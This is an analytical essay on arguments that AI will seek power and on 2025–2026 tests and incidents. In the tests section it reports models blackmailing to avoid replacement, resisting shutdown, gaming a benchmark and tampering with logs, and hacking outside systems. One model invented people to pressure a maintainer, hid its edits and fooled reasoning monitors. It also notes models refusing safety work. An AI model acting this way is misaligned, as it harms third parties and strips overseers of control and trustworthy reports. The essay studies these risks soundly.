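Only the claim about catastrophic pursuit supports the conclusion that humanity is in danger. Thorstad complains that its defenders mostly argue that power is useful. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

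It is also not enough to show that AI systems will be misaligned, because a misaligned system need not be dangerous. An AI that attached slightly too much value to people drinking green tea would be misaligned. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowering them to get it. Thorstad says that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to this.

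Thorstad is right to insist on the distinction, but the bank example assumes what is in dispute. He leaves the bank alone because his other values restrain him, and people who worry about AI doubt that developers can reliably give a system such values and be sure they will hold in new situations.

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem itself. One is that it doesn't show why an AI would try to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would explain only why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying. In the theorem's sense, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power tend to disempower others.

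Another objection is that the danger, as the theorem describes it, looks too easy to fix. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If 91 of these states replace shutdown in the ten-state example, there are 100 end states, and the agent's favourite is in Dreamland 91 times in 100. The agent therefore enters permanent confinement about nine times in ten, roughly as often as it previously avoided shutdown.

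Defenders of the theorem can accept this, in which case developers have an easy remedy. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the 91 ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them alike. If it gives all 91 the same reward, they count as a single state, and the chance that it prefers shutdown falls back to one in ten. But the same reasoning applies to the other nine states. If they are nine versions of one activity, the chance rises to one in two.

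The odds therefore depend on which differences between states matter to the agent, and the theorem can't determine that. I expect the general direction of the result to hold, since an agent that is running can bring about more outcomes that really differ than one that is switched off, but the precise odds probably don't hold.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by reshuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reshufflings that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Neither his upbringing nor an AI's training assigns values at random.

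This is the strongest objection to using the theorem as a forecast. Turner and colleagues anticipate it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem can still guide expectations about a capable agent when nobody knows its goals. That is of some use, because the key-collecting agent's developers thought they knew its goal and were wrong.

### How much power is on offer

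In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument. He models an agent that makes choices in a decision tree and has randomly generated preferences over the final outcomes, with no bias towards any of them. This avoids assuming that the agent adds up rewards over time. He defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes.

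If one option lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful option. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival is usually the more powerful option, because a destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, while a surviving one could probably get the same result by doing nothing and has other possibilities too.

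Most real choices are less clear-cut, because they open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should take the first option and rule the disaster out, because it is then certain of a good result, while the second option would give it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that wants one particular outcome should take the second option, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. So neither option gives more power by a measure that suits both agents. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

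He makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would rank having this power at or near the top of possible outcomes. If it had a good chance of getting it, it would be strongly tempted to try, unless it expected to do very well anyway or trying would badly set back its goals. But if future AI systems are among many powerful actors, none of whom can hope for such dominance, and trying to gain it is dangerous, instrumental convergence may predict little about them.

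On this argument, an intelligence explosion that left one system far ahead of every rival would give it more reason to seize power and more ability to do so. Slower progress, shared among many developers, would reduce both. Anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that AI seeks power, as well as the chance that it succeeds.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow is more doubtful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, those desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if only one action brings in resources. For example, if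 Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the delivery.

Gallow does find that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He concludes that these biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

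Gallow and Turner disagree less than they appear to. An agent with random desires is as likely to choose shutdown as not if staying switched on leads to one fixed future, but the odds become nine to one against shutdown if staying on lets it choose among nine futures. The later choices make the difference, and a bias towards options that leave more of them open is the third bias Gallow accepts. He denies that this is a general bias towards survival or power, though he allows that the two may coincide in particular decisions.

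Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and so uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his simplest results, though elementary, still show that an agent may make sacrifices and take risks to become more powerful. Treating an AI system's desires as random may also understate how likely it is to seek power. Companies want agents that can finish long, difficult tasks, and continued operation and extra resources help with those more reliably than with a randomly chosen desire.

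Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They compare this to a country that seeks power without obliterating all its rivals, perhaps because it cares a little about their people. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because countries have conquered many neighbours without exterminating them, and conquest by AI would be enough to disempower humanity.

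### Whether designers can simply leave the drives out

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs, thinks people who fear that AI will seek power are confusing intelligence with instinct. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence alone doesn't create a desire to dominate others. They said animals have a survival instinct because of evolution, which AI has not undergone. ThePrint reports that LeCun has repeated the argument since founding AMI Labs. According to Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*, he has also said that political and business leaders routinely manage people smarter than themselves, and predicted that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate".

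LeCun is right that AI doesn't inherit animal instincts, but an AI can have a reason to avoid being turned off without them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. Bostrom likewise says that an agent that doesn't value its own survival may still need to survive to get what it does value.

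The prediction about drives to submit is a better argument, and Omohundro's wording leaves room for it, since he says his drives appear "unless explicitly counteracted". The disagreement is over how hard it is to counteract them. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* examines the design that LeCun has proposed, which includes a module that plays roughly the part of innate human drives, such as the dislike of pain or the taste for sweet food. The critique argues that the system could turn out controllable and kind, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem about what goes into that module. Alignment researchers are working on that problem, which LeCun passes over when he says "simply".

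### Language agents

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents, which companies had begun to build, are safer than the kind of AI theorists had feared. A *language agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it act. A user states a goal in ordinary words, the model writes a plan, and the program carries it out and returns the results so that the model can adjust. The model has already learned from human writing a good deal about what people mean and what they consider wrong, so developers don't have to express human values as a formula. As Tarsney summarises the argument, such agents are easier to align reliably than agents trained by reinforcement learning.

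Thorstad uses the same argument against an example of Russell's, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. It listed sensible research strategies, and when he asked about the tumours, it refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He also thinks broad training leaves less room for misgeneralisation. Any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

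This makes the older stories, in which machines take instructions absurdly literally, much less plausible. The concern behind them remains, because an AI could understand what people want without pursuing it, just as a con artist understands his victims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that knows exactly why people would object to its plan and carries it out anyway. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise the right thing to say in a conversation, but is weaker evidence of what a model would do halfway through a long task, with access to other computers and a reward for finishing.

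Developers also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check, and a check can be misspecified just as the tomato-watering reward was. The agents of 2026 therefore combine the training that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini found reassuring with the training they thought riskier. Tarsney considers it unclear whether unwanted default tendencies will be hard to remove reliably from artificial agents. Gallow thinks that understanding the dangers of AI in general better will take "less speculation and more careful empirical work".

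## What AI systems have done in tests and incidents

Since 2025, researchers have given language agents a task and an opportunity to misbehave, to look for some of the behaviour that the theory of power-seeking predicts. During tests in the summer of 2026, agents also broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with those tests. An AI may behave this way because it has a goal of its own, such as staying switched on, or because it pursues its assigned task with too little restraint. The test may also be faulty, for instance because its designers left no acceptable way to succeed.

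### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. Each model could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Many models made such threats when they faced replacement, even if the company's plans didn't conflict with the goal it had assigned them.

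These results come closest, of all those in this section, to showing that a model had a goal of its own. But the researchers had deliberately closed off the gentler options, and a story about an AI facing shutdown and an executive having an affair suggests blackmail as the next step. A model trained on millions of stories may just be continuing this one. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test, which counts against this explanation. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case in ordinary use.

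Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether AI models would interfere with a shutdown. It had models work through maths problems and warned them partway that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were trying to reconcile an order to finish the problems with a conflicting order to let the computer turn off. They told the models that the shutdown took priority, and the interference stopped. Palisade later tested more models and found that some, including xAI's Grok 4, interfered despite explicit instructions not to.

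The sensitivity to wording suggests that most of this resistance to shutdown came from pursuing the assigned task. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown for the same reason, so the finding is less reassuring than it sounds. But a robot that stops resisting when given a clear order is much less dangerous than the one he had in mind.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared work on AI *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those attempts produced striking anecdotes and excitement, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of the signing copied what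 the trainers had just signed.

Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on scheming relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what counts as scheming, and too readily described models as wanting or believing things. They asked for better experiments and did not rule out scheming.

The criticism about control conditions applies less to the shutdown experiments, in which researchers ran many trials and varied the instructions. A single well-documented case can also show that a model is capable of something, which matters for safety even if nobody knows how often it happens. The warning about beliefs and desires has held up best, and Anthropic's findings a year later supported it.

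### Models that broke into real systems

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model still in internal testing, Veiga reports. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

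About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours they had worked out a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with its logs.

OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents pursued a passing score, so they resemble the agent that put a bucket over its head more than an employee who works too hard. Nothing suggests that they had plans beyond the test. But tampering with logs makes it harder to find out what happened, whatever the reason for it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI also asked the outside investigators to look only at those seven days, so the public depends mainly on the company's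 own account of what happened before and afterwards.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three other organisations, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

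The models behaved differently from one another once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company but attacked it anyway, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the same episode, it usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

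Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which it had deployed in June. The model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that none of this was real.

In July Anthropic had largely accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its staff had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the earlier history, and those copies were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. When staff edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still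 attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. A search of about 481 million records found no other incidents this serious. The company has an obvious interest in a mild verdict, though this one is fairly harsh. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

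### The AI Security Institute's own incident

In the last week of July, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert.

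Anthropic's reassurances about its own incidents don't apply to this one. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Another agent left messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real. They ran the model 25 times at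 each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

In separate runs, the researchers stopped the model and asked it about the attack. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared for a further step in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

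The agent obeyed in 22 of the 25 runs behind that last result, although headlines presented it as disobedience. An explicit prohibition worked far better than any amount of information about who would be hurt. The agent seems to treat harm to strangers as irrelevant unless the rules forbid it, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake about what was real.

Mythos 5's reasoning was also suspiciously one-sided. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited a file in his project meant for an AI coding assistant as evidence that he was simulated, though many human programmers have such files. Sometimes it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models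 for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task, but they lack the information about training to confirm this.

Eight models then went through 100 other simulated scenarios, in which each had a legitimate target but could go after an outsider instead.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
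| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column may matter as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because it expected to fail, so its record is weak evidence of what a more capable version would do. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

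The percentages also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's. Neither figure is an estimate of how often these models would misbehave in an office.

Anthropic published its own analysis of AISI's incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. It counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe and accused the model of overreach and dishonesty.

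### Were the tests to blame?

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The software developer Simon Willison thought this made the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". Veiga notes that observers made a similar point about the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. AISI accepts much of this. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without leaving the permitted area. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, its general-release model, would have blocked its three main incidents.

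These facts make the incidents a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary customer uses Claude or ChatGPT, but they don't fully explain the behaviour. A filter blocks attacks that a model attempts, so switching it off shows what the model will try. The faulty prompt is a better explanation, but AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. The simulated scenarios also gave the models a legitimate target.

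Developers and evaluators routinely run their strongest models unfiltered to measure what they can do, and AISI now regards agents in such privileged settings as a source of risk in their own right. Järviniemi and colleagues also point to incidents involving Meta and Google models, including one in which a Google model gained access to three outside systems. Meta had disclosed its case in early August.

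The October study meets the standards of *Lessons from a Chimp* much better than most earlier work does. It varies one kind of information systematically, compares models and counts outcomes. But it still relies on what models write about their own reasoning, which may not reflect what drives them, and "motivated reasoning" is the sort of mental language that Summerfield and colleagues warned about. Even without that term, what Mythos 5 did would still differ from what it answered.

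None of these experiments and incidents has produced good evidence of an AI pursuing a long-term plan of its own. In an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for one sign of such a plan by testing whether models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested, although two often refused to engage with safety-related work. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, were older and weaker than those of summer 2026. So the best explanation of the incidents is that the AIs recklessly pursued a task or a score, and faulty tests allowed their actions to affect real people. The danger depends on how much such an agent can do before someone stops it.

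### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and guided by more than 100 independent experts, appeared in February, five months before the first disclosures. As Veiga summarises it, the experts saw "early signs" of some of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control, but judged the systems of the time too weak to do so. The likelihood, nature and timing of the risk were "unusually ambiguous".

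The phrase "early signs" is now too weak. In July agents worked for days without their developer's knowledge, cooperated in the hundreds, deceived strangers and tried to alter records. Loss of control has already happened if the term includes brief incidents. But the experts meant something from which people could not easily recover, and their judgement about that still holds. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code at AISI, and staff shut everything down within the hour. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant.

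Anthropic tested new monitors that look for dangerous behaviour in a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Better results from newer models are hard to trust. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of the simulated runs. Anthropic's later models attacked far less but raised that possibility much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the change is because the models are safer and how much is because they are better at recognising a test.

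## Whether powerful AI would end human control, and whether that would be a catastrophe

The agents of summer 2026 did limited damage, partly because people could still stop them. The philosopher Bales (2024) argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if later systems became far more capable and sought power, humans would not necessarily lose it, because "power" can mean two things.

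### Power to act and power over people

*Power to* is the ability to get things done, while *power over* is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek *power to*, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients can do more with their lives too. But illegitimate *power over* someone always comes at that person's expense. Bales therefore rejects as invalid an argument that moves straight from "AI will gain power" to "humans will lose it", because it switches from one meaning of "power" to the other.

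He distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment:

- *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a team with its consent, and for its benefit, doesn't dominate it.
- *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter.
- *Disenfranchisement* means that humans lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. If it is permanent, this is what most people in the dispute mean by disempowerment.

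People could have no say in most of what happens without being incapacitated. Bales, for example, imagines AI systems building a civilisation across the Milky Way while humans keep the Earth and live well on it.

Bales accepts two better arguments. In one, AI systems seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. That makes sense only if the systems are strong enough to overpower humans but not so strong that they have no use for human work and nothing to fear. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. Even within it, force may not be the best method. Countries often trade for one another's labour because war is expensive and can fail. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from people with AI of their own.

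The other argument is that AI systems, without controlling anybody, might take land, energy and materials for their own purposes and leave people without enough. In the extreme version, from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI that doesn't hate people might still use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

Whether AI would incapacitate or disenfranchise humanity depends on what its goals cover. A system that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, can always use more. Bales thinks both outcomes are most likely if AI has unlimited goals like the second, although many systems with modest goals could together strip the world of resources.

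He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions hold, but he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative. Evidence since 2024 supports the assumption that AI will become very capable more strongly than the assumption that it will have unlimited goals. The agents that attacked outsiders in July 2026 had the narrow goal of getting a passing score.

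### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask what would save humanity from AI, so that sceptics have to defend a prediction of their own. They look ahead a few thousand years and count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, if its population stays drastically reduced, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices.

| How humanity survives | Main obstacle |
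|---|---|
| Technical plateau: AI never becomes powerful enough | Progress so far, and the money and talent behind it |
| Cultural plateau: people ban dangerous AI | Whoever carries on while others stop gains an advantage |
| Alignment: AI's goals don't lead it to destroy people | Competition over resources and over who is in control |
| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous AI | Small risks add up over time |

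A technical plateau that prevented only superintelligence might not keep humanity safe, because millions of AI systems with roughly human ability, running much of the economy and weaponry, could be dangerous through sheer numbers. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that familiar obstacles, such as a shortage of training data, may hold AI back for decades but probably not for millennia.

A ban would have to last just as long. They think an accident could bring one about, as the Hindenburg disaster ended passenger airship travel. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and governments haven't banned the machines that cause it. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and no small adjustment would have prevented it. By that standard, the break-ins of July 2026 were unlikely to lead to one, because the companies could blame faulty tests. Several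 executives later called for slower development, but no ban followed.

This part of the argument implies that a safety measure that prevents a small disaster might also prevent a ban that would have averted a larger disaster. Cappelen and colleagues recommend making political use of accidents that happen, but say this gives nobody a reason to cause one.

Alignment is less demanding than it sounds, because humanity could survive alongside an AI that was indifferent to it. An AI that cared only about mathematics, for example, might leave people alone. But companies have little use for an AI like that. If one flew off into space without harming anybody, its developers would go back to trying to build one they could use.

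In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that conflict needn't end in destruction, as rivalry between states shows, and that anyone who predicts destruction should explain how the conflict would get that far. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because they are comparably powerful, whereas humans may be unable to deter a superintelligence. This reply also weakens Bales's point about trade, because a much stronger party has a selfish reason to trade only if the weaker one can offer something useful or do serious damage.

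Oversight faces a problem of accumulation. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year. Over a thousand years, the total reaches 63%:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

To keep the total below 5%, people would have to hold the annual risk to about one in 20,000. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect that new dangers will sometimes arrive before the defences against them. Much of their pessimism comes from the long period they consider. At 0.1% a year, the risk over 20 years is only 2%, so oversight looks much more promising to someone who mainly wants to get through the next few decades.

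### Multiplying the failures

Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail. As with the four steps of the argument for danger, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of each protection failing if the earlier ones have failed.

| View | Progress doesn't stall | No lasting ban | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
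| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's final risk estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each protection differ only ninefold. Cappelen and colleagues think the obstacles make the strong optimist's view unreasonable, and they put the overall risk at 5% or more. To estimate the risk at no more than 5%, someone who gives extremely powerful AI only a 20% chance of ever arriving would still need to be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work.

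The 6.25% figure is easy to misuse. It is correct if the four failures are independent, or if each 50% already allows for the earlier failures. But rivalry between countries could both prevent a ban and push companies to cut corners on alignment and oversight. Suppose the world is equally likely to be a hard one, in which each protection fails 90% of the time, or an easy one, in which each fails 10% of the time. Each protection then has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is

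(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) ÷ 2 ≈ 33%

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) likewise argues that someone with no view either way should consider destruction more likely than it first appears, because the protections against it are linked.

An estimate can also be too high because it leaves out a way to survive. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, suggests that Cappelen and colleagues neglect futures with many superintelligent systems, and so may overestimate the danger. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, but doubt that they have missed much.

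The figures from Cappelen and colleagues are an upper limit only on the chance of destruction as they define it. If AI systems ruled the world but left people free in their private lives, they would count humanity as having survived, even though it could no longer steer its future. The chance of disempowerment could therefore be higher than their figures.

### Whether people would have time to act

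Many sceptics expect people to step in long before all four protections fail. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. It holds that for superintelligence to become a threat, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to switch it off. They could intervene at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building a doomsday computer. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.

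Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie emphasise in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres. In a passage quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, they expect a superintelligence to preserve humans because it would see that we are as fundamental to its existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours. This is a good argument against early extinction but a poor one against disempowerment, since people need plants and give them no say in anything. The protection would also end once machines could run mines, factories and power stations without human workers, which Richards and his co-authors think is a long way off.

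Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints after superintelligence would help much. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, and hack into facilities. It could copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. People might also depend on it as much as it depended on them, because it could be so deeply embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

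These replies depend heavily on how superintelligence is defined. A system defined as far better than people at planning and persuasion can probably get past most obstacles, but one that was brilliant at programming and mediocre at strategy might not. However, the incidents of July 2026 showed that agents well short of superintelligence can already break into outside systems and work for days without their developer noticing.

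It seems easier to stop a superintelligence before it is built, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before they had finished it, and their rivals would have to stop too. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked developers to pause their largest projects for six months, and no leading company did. An intelligence explosion would leave even less time to reach agreement. Reversing course also gets harder with each year that businesses and governments adopt AI more deeply.

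Engineers have made aircraft safer by learning from crashes, but Swoboda and colleagues warn that humanity would probably get only one chance with superintelligence. Even a sound version of the checkpoints argument shows only that people could prevent a catastrophe, not that they will.

### Whether defensive AI would keep pace

LeCun argues that defenders will also have powerful AI, so people won't need to respond to dangerous AI quickly enough on their own. Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add a similar idea as a fifth way to survive, in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones.

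They offer a simple model in its favour. Suppose a superintelligence has a 60% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 60% chance of survival. If there are many, about 60% of them will be aligned. If all the systems bargain peacefully, the aligned ones will end up with roughly 60% of the world's resources, and humanity will survive. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 60% share to a 60% chance of everything.

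But the systems might fight, and it might be easier to destroy humanity than to protect it. Aligned systems might also be weaker, if making an AI safe reduces its abilities. In the model, each system's chance of being aligned is also independent of the others'. But companies that train their systems by similar methods could give them all the same flaw, and a thousand systems would then offer little more protection than one.

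Defences that keep pace with AI may not be enough either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. If both grow equally fast, the gap stays the same, but it may already be dangerous. If AI's capabilities grow faster, existing safeguards may still be adequate for a while. LeCun's argument depends on defences being good enough at every stage, and keeping pace doesn't guarantee that.

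### What extinction would require

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. Evidence that AI could cause an enormous disaster isn't enough to show that it could kill everyone, because people live in widely scattered places and different circumstances, and some may adapt.

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely to cause it and pandemics a bigger threat. Extinction would be difficult partly because even a disease that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive.

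Michael Vermeer, who led the study, thinks an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt it as an objective, gain control of physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep operating after society collapsed to kill the survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom.

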